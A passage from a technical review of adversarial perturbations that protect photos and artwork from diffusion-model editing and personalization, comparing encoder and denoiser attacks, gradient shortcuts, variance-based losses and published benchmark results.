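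The software then discards the activations and does the same for the step before. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the software must also save that noise, or the repeated step would give a different result.

The saved codes take up very little space. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, Stable Diffusion's latent code has 16,384 numbers, or 64 kilobytes at 32 bits each. A hundred codes take up less than 7 megabytes, while the activations from a single denoiser pass take up gigabytes. But each step needs an additional forward pass. In the example with 40 iterations and 4 steps, the denoiser makes 320 forward passes instead of 160, while the number of backward passes stays the same.

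Three recent studies illustrate how much computation these gradients require, but none measures image protection. Two attack other targets, and one uses a diffusion model to fool classifiers.

In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) attacked models that remove background noise from speech, aiming to make the cleaned recording contain different words from the original. Their diffusion model used 25 denoising steps and the attack ran for 150 iterations, so each recording required 3,750 denoising steps before any recomputation. Checkpointing made memory use almost independent of the number of steps but roughly doubled the computation.

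Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked image classifiers that first purify their input with a diffusion model or an energy-based model, another kind of generative model that changes the image in many small steps. They measured memory and time on an energy-based purifier. With ordinary backpropagation, memory use grew in proportion to the number of purification steps and exceeded the GPU's capacity beyond 150 steps. Their checkpointed version, MEFA, kept memory constant but took twice as long. An attack of 100 PGD steps on some of these purifiers can still take several days.

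Du and colleagues also compared full gradients with BPDA, a method that needs less computation because it substitutes a simpler function for the purifier during the backward pass. Against one diffusion-based purifier, the classifier kept 76.5% accuracy under the BPDA attack but only 35.5% under the full-gradient attack. The purifier had looked much safer than it was because BPDA's gradients were poor. A protective perturbation could look weak for the same reason if its developers lacked the compute for the full gradient.

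Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, avoid saving even the latent codes. They use Stable Diffusion to make natural-looking images that fool classifiers, and report that the memory needed by earlier attacks of this kind grows roughly linearly with the number of denoising steps. They make each step reversible by keeping two copies of the latent code, $a$ and $b$, and updating them in turn. A simplified update is $a' = a + g(b)$, where $g$ involves the denoiser. Going backward, the software has $a'$ and $b$, so it can recover $a = a' - g(b)$.

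With a perturbation inserted at step 20 of 50, this method reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 GB. The share of images that fooled other classifiers hardly changed (67.1% before, 67.3% after). The method needs two denoiser calls per step, one for each copy.

### Dropping the denoiser's Jacobian

Xue and colleagues found a cheaper way to compute AdvDM's attack. They keep its loss but drop one factor from the chain rule, the denoiser's Jacobian $J_\theta$:

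$$\nabla_x L = 2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; J_{\mathcal{E}}^{\top} \underbrace{J_{\theta}^{\top}}_{\text{dropped}} \left(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - \varepsilon\right)$$

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives: $J_{\mathcal{E}}$ holds the encoder's and $J_\theta$ the denoiser's. For a latent code of 16,384 numbers, $J_\theta$ has about 268 million entries. Backpropagation never writes this table out, but multiplying by it takes a backward pass through the denoiser. Without it, what remains is

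$$\nabla_x L \approx 2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; J_{\mathcal{E}}^{\top} \left(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - \varepsilon\right)$$

The prediction error still depends on the denoiser, but a forward pass is enough to compute it. One iteration of the attack works as follows:

1. Encode the picture and record the encoder's activations.
2. Add noise to the latent code at a random timestep.
3. Run the denoiser forward with recording switched off, and subtract the true noise from its prediction.
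4. Pass the difference backward through the encoder, as if it were a fixed gradient on the latent code.
5. Take a PGD step on the picture and clip it to the budget.

The factor $2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is positive and PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it makes no difference when each iteration uses one timestep. For the example of 40 iterations, the methods compare as follows, without guidance:

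| Method | Forward denoiser passes | Backward denoiser passes | Denoising steps whose activations are in memory at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit with 4 steps, full gradient | 160 | 160 | 4 |
| The same with checkpointing | 320 | 160 | 1 |
| One random timestep (AdvDM) | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| One random timestep, Jacobian dropped | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the Jacobian means replacing it with the identity matrix, as *DIA* describes it. The resulting gradient can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the added noise at one position is 0.5 and the denoiser predicts 0.9. The error is 0.4, so the shortcut raises the latent code there. If raising the code lowers the prediction, this step reduces the error, which the attack is meant to increase.

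There is another way to justify the shortcut. Poole and colleagues had introduced it in *DreamFusion* (2022) under the name score distillation sampling, to generate 3D objects from text. As Xue and colleagues explain, it follows the gradient of a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of noised codes:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_t|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z_t)\right) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z_t|x) - \log p_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

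Here $q$ is the distribution of noised codes for this picture, and $p_\theta$ is the distribution that the model has learned for all pictures. The average of the first term is constant, because noising adds the same amount of randomness to any picture. The gradient of $\log p_\theta$ with respect to $z_t$ is proportional to $-\varepsilon_\theta$, since the predicted noise points away from likely codes. The only other factor in the chain rule is the derivative of $z_t$ with respect to $x$, which does not involve the denoiser. Subtracting the true noise $\varepsilon$ reduces the variance of the estimate without changing its average, because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero. The result is the shortcut's gradient, apart from a weight that depends on $t$. Gradient ascent moves the picture's code away from codes that are likely under the model.

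### Time, memory and strength

Xue and colleagues ran 100 iterations on each image with a perturbation budget of 16/255. AdvDM and Mist took about 65 seconds and 16 GB, while the shortcut took about 30 seconds and 8 GB. PhotoGuard's encoder attack had the same rounded figures as the shortcut even though it never runs the denoiser, so the timings are too coarse to show how much time the denoiser's forward passes add. The shortcut reduces a white-box attack's time and memory to about those of an encoder-only attack, but the attacker still needs the denoiser's weights.

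The shortcut was about as effective as AdvDM against SDEdit, even though Du and colleagues found that approximate gradients through a purifier performed badly. At the weakest of three editing strengths, AdvDM reached an FID of 251.8 and the shortcut 242.5, compared with 62.4 for unprotected images. Both had an LPIPS of 0.511. At the strongest setting, the shortcut had a slightly higher FID and a slightly lower LPIPS. Xue and colleagues attribute the similar results to the encoder, which they believe accounts for most of the attack's effect.

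Guo and colleagues independently tested AdvDM and the shortcut as baselines for their own attack. They protected 1,000 images and edited them with five kinds of prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. The two methods' average LPIPS scores never differed by more than about 0.005.

Faster iterations also let a protector run more of them in the same time. At the speeds Xue and colleagues measured, the 65 seconds that AdvDM needs for 100 iterations would allow more than 200 with the shortcut. Comparisons at equal numbers of iterations therefore favour methods with slower iterations. *DiffusionGuard* (2024) instead gave every method 90 seconds of PGD per image, and PhotoGuard was the strongest of the existing protections overall. This comparison is fair in time but not in memory, because all the methods ran on a graphics processor with 80 GB.

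### Lowering the loss instead of raising it

Xue and colleagues also tried PGD in the opposite direction, making the noise easier to predict. The edited pictures came out blurred, even though this change ought to help the editor. The reason may be that lowering the divergence moves the picture's code toward codes that are more likely under the model. In a simplified case where the model has learned only a set of training images, this means moving toward their average, and an average of many images is blurry. Real models generalize beyond their training images, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

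How well the method protects depends on the measure. At the weakest editing strength, lowering the loss with the shortcut gave a lower FID than raising it (206.0 against 242.5) but a higher LPIPS (0.535 against 0.511). In a survey of 53 people, the version that lowers the loss scored 4.34 out of 5 for protection, where 5 means that everyone ranked it first, compared with 3.23 for PhotoGuard's encoder attack and 2.03 for AdvDM. This version also scored highest for how natural the protected image looked, because its perturbation tends to follow edges already in the image.

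The shortcut compares less favorably with the full gradient when the attack lowers the loss. The full gradient gave an LPIPS of 0.604, well above the shortcut's 0.535, and the gap remained at the other two editing strengths. The advantage of lowering the loss does not extend to personalization. For textual inversion, Xue and colleagues rated lowering the loss among the weakest of their methods and raising it among the strongest.

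## Why the image encoder is easier to attack than the denoiser

Xue and colleagues think their shortcut works because the encoder is much easier to attack than the denoiser. If they are right, a protector loses little by attacking the encoder alone.

The order of steps in an edit makes it plausible that the encoder is easier to attack than the denoiser. The encoder processes the photograph once, before the prompt has any effect, and adds almost no randomness. A protector with the same encoder can therefore predict the latent code closely, as long as the editor does not alter the picture first. The denoiser receives this code mixed with random noise, and its output also depends on the prompt and the timestep. A perturbation aimed at the denoiser has to work for many combinations of noise, prompt and timestep.

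### Small pixel changes and large latent changes

Xue and colleagues compared the largest change to any number in the latent code with the largest change to any pixel value, after normalizing both:

$$r = \frac{\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x)\|_\infty}{\|\delta\|_\infty}$$

For AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard's encoder attack, the latent change was much larger than the pixel change, in some cases ten times larger. AdvDM's result is the most informative because its loss has no term for the size of the latent change, yet using PGD to raise the noise-prediction error still produced large latent changes.

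For example, if pixel values run from −1 to 1, a budget of 16/255 of the full range allows a change of about 0.125. In a model that denoises pixels directly, noising shrinks this change to 0.1 at a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. If an encoder first enlarges the change tenfold, the denoiser receives a shift of 1.0 at the same step, which is larger than the noise's standard deviation. Most numbers in the latent code may move less than this, since $r$ compares only the largest changes.

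Xue and colleagues also encoded protected images and decoded them without running the denoiser. The results already had the same flaws as the edits, with distorted colours for AdvDM and the target pattern for Mist and PhotoGuard. An edit can apparently fail even when the denoiser works normally, because the code it receives already represents a damaged picture. However, the paper's SDEdit examples use strengths of 0.2 and 0.3, and such light edits keep much of their source anyway.

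Adding a denoiser loss to the encoder loss made little difference to editing. At the weakest editing strength, Mist, which combines the two losses, reached an FID of 346.7, compared with 342.5 for the encoder loss alone with the same target image.

### Perturbing the latent code directly

None of this rules out that the denoiser has weaknesses of its own. To test it separately, researchers skip the encoder and let PGD change the latent code itself:

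$$\max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty \le \eta_z} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[\, \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(z_0+\delta_z) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\; t)\|^2 \,\right]$$

When Xue and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.5 on their normalized scale, nearly ten times their pixel budget, the denoiser's noise predictions still looked reasonable.

Yang, Cao and colleagues ran a similar test with fine-tuning in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025). They adapted Anti-DreamBooth's alternating method to perturb latent codes, using 20 rounds of five PGD steps and a budget of 16/255. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth for 500 steps directly on the perturbed codes, without decoding and re-encoding them. The decoded codes showed an unexpected change of style,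 but the fine-tuned model produced images much like them, so the attack had changed the training data slightly without preventing the model from learning it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that PGD is much less effective without the encoder's gradients. But their attack could also be weak because it changes the latent code less. Its budget of 16/255 allows a latent change of only about 0.06, whereas a pixel attack with the same nominal budget can move the latent code several times further. Xue and colleagues avoid this problem by using a larger budget, but they show only the predicted noise, not finished edits. Both groups rely mainly on example pictures.

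*Preventing Latent Diffusion Model-Based Image Mimicry via Angle Shifting and Ensemble Learning* (2025) attributes part of the denoiser's robustness to a cancellation between the perturbation and the estimated noise. This could happen if the denoiser treats the perturbation as noise. For example, suppose a perturbation raises one number in the noised code by 0.06, at a step where $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ is 0.6. The denoiser's noise prediction then rises by 0.1. The estimate of the clean code subtracts 0.6 times the prediction, which removes the 0.06 that the perturbation added.

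### Differences inside the UNet

Yang and colleagues also measured where a perturbation takes effect inside a denoiser. They used a pixel-space diffusion model, which has no encoder and is of the kind that editors can use for purification. They perturbed 200 images of 256 by 256 pixels to raise the noise-prediction loss at timesteps from 1 to 100, using 150 PGD steps and a budget of 16/255. Then they passed the clean and perturbed versions through the UNet and computed the mean squared difference between the two after each of its 37 blocks (18 that shrink the array, one in the middle and 18 that enlarge it).

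The clean and perturbed versions barely differed in the shrinking blocks and the middle block. The difference peaked partway through the enlarging blocks, then fell before the output. Yang and colleagues suggest that the direct links between matching levels, which they call residual connections, cause this pattern. The effect of the perturbation builds up as the features pass through the network. But the last enlarging blocks also receive features directly from the first shrinking blocks, where the two versions are still almost the same, and these features dilute the accumulated difference.

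This explanation fits the pattern, but Yang and colleagues did not test it by removing or changing the links. They also tested only timesteps with the low noise levels relevant to purification, so the pattern may differ in a strong edit.

### Diffusion models without an encoder

If the encoder is the weak part, the same attacks should fail on models that denoise pixels directly. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) perturbed images to raise the noise-prediction loss of three latent and three pixel models, then edited the images with SDEdit. The table gives the FID of the edits, where a higher value means a stronger attack.

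| Model | What it denoises | Clean images | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Latent code | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent code | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent code | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
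| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The fairest comparison is between DiT-XL/2 and Guided Diffusion, which both generate ImageNet-style pictures at 256 by 256 pixels. The largest perturbation budget raised the FID by 89 for DiT-XL/2 and by 1 for Guided Diffusion. DiT-XL/2 uses a diffusion transformer, so the vulnerability of latent models does not depend on having a UNet. The result for DeepFloyd's second stage is weaker evidence because that stage also receives a low-resolution copy of the image, which Xue and Chen left unperturbed.

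PhotoGuard's end-to-end diffusion attack and a targeted attack on the denoiser failed on pixel models too. Xue and Chen's explanation is that the encoder amplifies the small perturbation, while a pixel denoiser receives it unamplified and has learned to handle Gaussian noise at many levels. A later workshop version of the paper, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, reports that adaptive attacks designed for pixel models also fail.

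*Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a successful attack against SDEdit on pixel models. The attack, AtkPDM, pushes the UNet's middle-block features for the protected image away from those for the clean one, rather than raising the noise-prediction loss. It therefore acts directly on a part of the network that barely reacted in Yang and colleagues' test. A VAE unrelated to the target model helps keep the protected image natural-looking.

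AtkPDM's success shows that a denoiser can resist one loss and still be vulnerable to another. However, AtkPDM limits visible changes through a similarity measure on image features instead of a fixed limit per pixel, so a pixel model might still resist attacks under Xue and Chen's budgets.

Yang and colleagues had more limited success with AntiPure, a white-box attack on a pixel model used for purification. It adds two terms to the noise-prediction loss. One strengthens fine detail in small patches of the model's estimate of the clean image. The other makes the noise prediction for a wrong timestep resemble the one for the correct timestep, so that the model has trouble adapting its denoising to the noise level.

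After purification and DreamBooth training on CelebA-HQ faces, AntiPure gave an identity score of 0.611, where a lower score means better protection. The noise-prediction loss alone gave 0.629, Anti-DreamBooth gave 0.642, and unprotected, unpurified photographs gave 0.694. AntiPure was the strongest of these methods, but the generated faces still resembled the person.

### A possible cause in the encoder's training

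Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, trace fragile latent codes to the way VAEs learn. During training, the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ has to reconstruct the image from a code drawn at random around the mean $\mu$. If the variance $\sigma^2$ is small, a linear approximation of the decoder gives the expected squared reconstruction error:

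$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\|x - \mathcal{D}(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\|^2\right] \approx \|x-\mathcal{D}(\mu)\|^2 + \sigma^2\, T(\mu), \qquad T(\mu) = \mathrm{Tr}\left(J_{\mathcal{D}} J_{\mathcal{D}}^{\top}\right)$$

$J_{\mathcal{D}}$ contains the decoder's derivatives at $\mu$, so $T(\mu)$ measures how strongly small changes in the code affect the image. The second term is never negative and is zero when $\sigma$ is zero, so training reduces the variance. For example, if $T(\mu)$ is 100, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers this part of the error from 1 to 0.25. The term that pulls the posterior toward a standard normal distribution is too weak to keep the variance from shrinking.

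The encoder then outputs almost the same code every time for a given input, so the decoder is rarely trained on nearby codes. In a two-dimensional toy example, Li and colleagues found that the codes gathered in a thin, needle-like region. Small random steps during sampling could move a code out of this region, and the decoder then produced invalid results. They replaced the usual regularization with a penalty that grows as the variance shrinks, roughly $\lambda/\sigma^2$. Balancing this penalty against the pressure to shrink the variance gives $\sigma = (\lambda/T(\mu))^{1/4}$, so the variance stays larger where the decoder is less sensitive.

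Li and colleagues study the random errors of diffusion sampling, not adversarial perturbations. Their analysis could help explain why a shift in the latent code does so much damage, since the shifted code may lie outside the region where the decoder works well. It does not explain why a small pixel change causes a large shift, because that depends on the encoder's derivatives and $T(\mu)$ contains only the decoder's. An encoder that produces a compact set of codes could even be less sensitive, because it maps very different pictures to nearby codes. The training loss they analyse contains no perturbed images, so it does not directly discourage a sensitive encoder, but this is an inference from the loss that they did not test.

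### Edits that survive an encoder attack

Results from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, seem to contradict the case for the encoder. They attacked different components with the same kind of loss, which pushes a component's output for the perturbed image as far as possible from its output for the clean one. They used a budget of 0.1 and 15 PGD steps, then compared edits of the clean and perturbed images. The UNet attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 targeted its residual convolution blocks. Lower values mean a stronger attack:

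| What the attack disrupts | PSNR, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SSIM, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PSNR, InstructPix2Pix | SSIM, InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 15.58 | 0.226 | 9.89 | 0.125 |
| UNet features | 11.82 | 0.076 | 11.87 | 0.153 |
| Nothing (random noise) | 15.49 | 0.198 | 12.13 | 0.197 |

On Stable Diffusion, the encoder attack did no more damage than random noise. Moving the latent code away from its original position evidently does not guarantee that the edit will fail.

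The amount of noise in the edit is one likely reason. Zhang and colleagues used an editing strength of 0.7, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 in Xue and colleagues' examples. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.09, a change in the latent code shrinks to 0.3 times its size, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.95. The results for InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures according to written instructions, fit this explanation. This model also gives the denoiser the source image's latent code without added noise at every step, and the encoder attack on it was the strongest of the three by PSNR and SSIM. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

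The direction of the latent change probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues only maximized the size of the change, while PhotoGuard and Mist pull the latent code toward a chosen target. The encoder attack also ran for only 15 steps, so it may not have reached full strength.

The table also does not show that the UNet is weaker when attacked in isolation, because Zhang and colleagues perturbed pixels in every case. The gradient of the UNet attack therefore also passed through the encoder and could exploit its sensitivity. However, the UNet's features seem to indicate which latent changes will survive the added noise, information that PGD cannot get from the encoder's output alone.

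Even on InstructPix2Pix, the edits still followed the prompt after the encoder attack. Their CLIP score fell only from 34.45 to 33.94, while the UNet attack lowered it to 31.65. Salman and colleagues' encoder attack had the same limitation.

### Personalization

Encoder attacks can also work against personalization, as Liang and Wu showed with DreamBooth. Fine-tuning usually leaves the encoder unchanged, so the training data includes the shifted latent code at every step.

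For textual inversion, the denoiser's loss is more useful than the encoder's, because textual inversion leaves the denoiser unchanged and a perturbation is therefore used against the same network it was computed on. Xue and colleagues' rough ratings put AdvDM above PhotoGuard's encoder attack here, and Liang and Wu's FID values also favoured the denoiser term. In both cases the perturbation still passes through the encoder, so the advantage comes from using the denoiser to choose how to change the latent.

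Yang and colleagues argue that editing is harder to disrupt than personalization, because the perturbation can't alter what a frozen model has learned. In one test, they perturbed latent codes directly and edited them with MasaCtrl, which needs no fine-tuning. The edits changed little, apart from slight noise in the background of one picture.

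## Encoder-only attacks on the position and variance of the latent code

A protector can attack either the mean or the variance that the VAE encoder outputs for each number in the latent code. PhotoGuard and Glaze change the code's position, which depends on the mean. Newer attacks raise the variance until the sampled code is mostly random.

### Pulling the code toward a grey image

Salman and colleagues built the simplest of these attacks for PhotoGuard. They choose a target latent code $z_{\mathrm{targ}}$, for example that of a plain grey image, and bring the photograph's code as close to it as the perturbation budget allows:

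$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\mathrm{targ}}\|_2^2$$

This formula treats the encoder's output as a single code, so it doesn't use the predicted variance. The attack encodes the grey image once, then uses PGD to reduce the squared distance. Salman and colleagues used 200 iterations, a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255.

Suppose an image had only two pixel values and its latent code only two numbers. The photograph's code is (1.0, −0.5) and the grey image's code is (0.2, 0.1). The differences are 0.8 and −0.6, so the loss is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Raising the first pixel value by 0.01 changes the code by (0.04, 0.01), and raising the second by the same amount changes it by (−0.02, 0.03). By the chain rule, the gradient is 5.2 for the first pixel value and −6.8 for the second. PGD therefore lowers the first and raises the second. After one step of 0.01,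 the code is (0.94, −0.48) and the loss is 0.88. If the encoder keeps responding in the same way, eight steps bring the code to (0.52, −0.34) and the loss to 0.30. With a budget of 0.08, the attack ends there, with the code still well short of the target.

The formula is a better guide for reimplementing the attack than the paper's pseudocode. In the pseudocode, each iteration subtracts the accumulated perturbation from an image that already includes the earlier subtractions. If the gradient's sign stayed the same, a pixel would move by 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the first four iterations, for a total of 20, which exceeds the budget of 16. This is presumably an error in the write-up.

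After the encoder attack, Stable Diffusion 1.5 could no longer turn a white cow in a beach photograph into a realistic black one. The edits still followed the prompt, however, because a grey target only replaces the content of the photograph.

### Glaze and the choice of target

*Glaze* (2023) applies the same idea to artistic style. An artist adds a perturbation, which the paper calls a cloak, to each picture before posting it. If an imitator fine-tunes a model on the cloaked pictures, the model learns a wrong internal representation of the artist's style. When prompted for a new picture in that style, it produces one in a recognizably different style.

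To achieve this, the cloak has to change the features that a network extracts from the picture. *Latent Diffusion Shield* describes Glaze as a targeted attack on the feature extractor of text-to-image models. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, count it among the attacks that shift an image's encoding relative to a reference. With $\Phi$ for the feature extractor and $D$ for a measure of distance, such attacks have the form

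$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; D\left(\Phi(x+\delta),\, z_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

PhotoGuard's encoder attack takes $\Phi$ to be the VAE encoder and $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to be the code of a grey image. Glaze requires a reference that represents a different style.

The target therefore determines how the misuse fails. A grey target is meant to produce an obviously broken edit, while a style target can produce a good picture that doesn't look like the artist's work. A target with a strong texture, like Mist's, can leave that texture visible in the output. An attack without a target may have little effect, as Zhang's group found in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

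Qiu and colleagues compared many protections at the same budget of 8/255. The table gives FID averaged over five datasets, with three fine-tuning methods and three editing methods. A higher FID means stronger protection. PID is an earlier method that perturbs both the encoder's mean and the logarithm of its variance.

| Protection | FID, personalization | FID, editing |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 22.2 | 5.6 |
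| PhotoGuard | 32.2 | 23.2 |
| PID | 34.1 | 27.7 |
| Glaze | 138.8 | 49.0 |
| Mist | 143.2 | 48.3 |

Glaze did about as well as Mist, although Mist's loss also includes the denoiser. PhotoGuard was only slightly better than random noise against personalization. Its target may partly explain this, but the methods differ in other ways, and the 8/255 budget is half of PhotoGuard's own. The editing tests also put all of these methods at a disadvantage, because Qiu and colleagues added noise up to step 700, where a shift in the latent code shrinks to about a fifth of its original size.

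They also measured the cosine similarity between the latent codes of protected images and those of the clean images. It averaged about 0.65 across existing protections, where 1 means that two codes point in the same direction. Much of the original picture evidently remains in the code. However, the average includes methods such as AdvDM that have no target code, so it doesn't show how close PhotoGuard or Glaze gets to its target.

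### What a large variance does to the code

In *Variance as a Catalyst*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed AntiPure) propose a different way to attack the encoder. They found that a larger variance of the latent code distorts the generated images more, and a large enough one erases their content completely. They want a model fine-tuned on someone's photographs to produce pure noise instead of a flawed but recognizable face.

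The phrase "variance of VAE latent code" in their abstract could mean either $\sigma^2$, the variance that the encoder predicts for each number in the code, or the spread of the numbers within a single code. For example, a code with means of 2 and −2 and predicted variances of 0.0001 is widely spread but almost the same every time the model samples it. A code with means of 0 and predicted variances of 9 is different each time.

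The best evidence suggests that "variance" in the 2025 paper means the encoder's predicted variance, $\sigma^2$. *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts that paper's Laplace-based loss and parameter settings, and applies the loss to $\sigma^2$. This evidence is second-hand, and a Laplace-based loss could also measure the spread of the code's values. Below, "variance" means the predicted variance.

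A large $\sigma$ is destructive because the code is drawn as $z_0 = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. Normally $\sigma$ is tiny and the code is nearly equal to $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 1 and a perturbation raises $\sigma$ to 3, the drawn number usually depends more on chance than on the photograph. At a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the noised code then contains 0.8 from the photograph, encoder noise with a standard deviation of 2.4, and diffusion noise with a standard deviation of 0.6.

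Fine-tuning trains the denoiser to predict only the diffusion noise. The encoder's noise counts as part of the picture, so the model learns that pictures of this person consist largely of noise, which probably explains the pure-noise outputs. Adding more diffusion noise shrinks the photograph's contribution and the encoder's noise by the same factor, so the photograph becomes no clearer relative to the encoder's noise.

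As a countermeasure, an editor or imitator can use $\mu$ as the latent code instead of drawing a random one, which removes $\sigma$ from the formula. The perturbation would then work only to the extent that it had changed $\mu$.

### How easily a perturbation changes the variance

Encoders often output the logarithm of the variance, and the software then takes the exponential to get $\sigma^2$. A small increase in the output can therefore greatly increase the variance. For example, adding 5 to the log-variance multiplies the variance by about 148.

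Qiu and colleagues estimated Lipschitz constants for the encoder's two branches. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can multiply the size of a change in its input. For Stable Diffusion 1's encoder, the estimates were 0.67 for the mean and 5.59 for $\sigma$. Across five encoders, including those of Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL, the constant for $\sigma$ was 4.5 to 14.6 times as large as the one for the mean.

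A constant below 1 means that the latent mean changes less than the image does. Xue and colleagues found latent changes up to ten times larger than the pixel changes, but the two results can both be right if the two groups measured size differently. Xue and colleagues compared the largest single changes. Suppose a perturbation moves all 786,432 pixel values by 0.125 and all 16,384 latent numbers by 0.5. The largest change grows fourfold, but the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares) falls from about 111 to 64, because there are far fewer latent numbers than pixel values.

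*VOID* uses the sensitivity of $\sigma$ directly. Its loss includes the sum of all the predicted standard deviations, which the protector raises with PGD. *VOID* also attacks the denoiser, so it is a white-box method. Its high scores (an FID of 404.9 for personalization and 325.8 for editing, in the same test as above) therefore don't measure the encoder part's contribution separately.

### The Laplace-based loss

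The loss that *Location Matters* takes from the 2025 paper is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; L_{\mathrm{LA}} = \sum_j \frac{|\sigma_j^2(x+\delta) - \mu_0|}{b}$$

where $j$ runs over all the numbers in the latent code. The name comes from the Laplace distribution, whose density depends on the absolute distance from a centre $\mu_0$, divided by a scale $b$. With the settings $\mu_0 = 0$ and $b = 1$, and because a variance can't be negative, the loss is just the sum of all the predicted variances. For variances of 0.01 and 0.04, it is 0.05. Its derivative with respect to each variance is always 1, so the gradient doesn't fade as the variance grows.

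Yang, Wang and colleagues say that this loss follows the direction of fastest variance growth and makes each step locally optimal. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Let $V$ be the total variance. For a small change $d$ to the image,

$$V(x+d) \approx V(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\, d_i$$

If no pixel value may change by more than $s$, the increase in $V$ under the linear approximation is largest when each one changes by the full $s$ in the direction that raises $V$. This is a PGD step on $L_{\mathrm{LA}}$. However, a sequence of such steps need not reach the largest possible variance.

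The same approximation explains their criticism of earlier losses, whose gradient signs often don't match the direction of variance growth. For example, if the derivatives of $V$ with respect to three pixel values are 3, 1 and −2, and the step size is 0.01, the Laplace-based loss moves the values up, up and down, which raises $V$ by 0.06. A loss that moves all three down changes $V$ by 0.01 × (−3 − 1 + 2) = −0.02, so the variance shrinks.

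PhotoGuard's loss measures only the distance between codes, so its steps increase the variance only by accident. A loss that includes the variance can have the same problem if it only rewards difference from the clean image. Raising or lowering the log-variance by 3 makes an equally large difference, but raising it multiplies the variance by about 20, while lowering it divides the variance by about 20. This could be one reason PID did so poorly in Qiu and colleagues' comparison even though it perturbs the log-variance.

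Failing to raise the variance of the latent code is a flaw only if variance matters more than position. The derivation doesn't establish whether it does, and Glaze and Mist disrupted personalization in the same comparison without a variance loss term.

### The Lagrange Entropy-based loss

Yang, Wang and colleagues also criticize earlier losses for optimizing inefficiently when variances are distributed differently. They propose a second loss, the Lagrange Entropy-based loss, to address both this problem and the mismatched signs. In their conference slides, they associate it with ample room for optimization and stable progress.

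When the encoder outputs log-variances, the effect of changing one of them on a plain sum of variances depends on the starting variance. Raising a log-variance by 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the sum if the variance was 1, but only about 0.001 if it was 0.01. The latent values with the largest variances therefore dominate the gradient. Measures based on entropy can avoid this imbalance. The entropy of a Gaussian is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$, so raising the log-variance by 0.1 always adds 0.05.

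More even progress doesn't necessarily mean better protection. When Yang, Li and colleagues compared losses on 10 people from CelebA-HQ, the Laplace-based loss lowered the identity score to 0.07, the Lagrange Entropy-based loss to 0.25, and a mean-squared-error loss to 0.37. They changed only 5% of the pixels, though, and the losses could rank differently when a perturbation may cover the whole image.

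### Tests on faces

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested both losses on CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2 and reported better protection than earlier methods on both datasets. Models fine-tuned on the protected photographs produced pure noise, with no trace of the person's identity. According to the slides, the protection still beat earlier methods when they reduced the perturbation budget to 8/255. They also tested it on paintings from WikiArt and on image editing with ControlNet, which guides the model with structural information such as edges or poses.

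*Location Matters*, by a different group, also tests the Laplace-based loss. Its method, SEAL, changes only 5% of the pixels in a photograph (13,107 of 262,144), by up to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 13/255). SEAL scores every pixel position, perturbs those with the highest scores, and updates the scores along with the perturbation. A penalty keeps the changed pixels from clustering around the eyes, nose and mouth, where people would notice them.

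For each dataset, Yang, Li and colleagues protected four photographs of each of 50 people and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them with DreamBooth. The table shows results on VGGFace2 for the prompt "a photo of sks person". SDS(−) is the version of Xue and colleagues' shortcut that makes the noise easier to predict.

| Protection | PSNR of the protected photograph | Pictures without a detectable face | Identity score (lower is better protection) |
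|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% | 0.67 |
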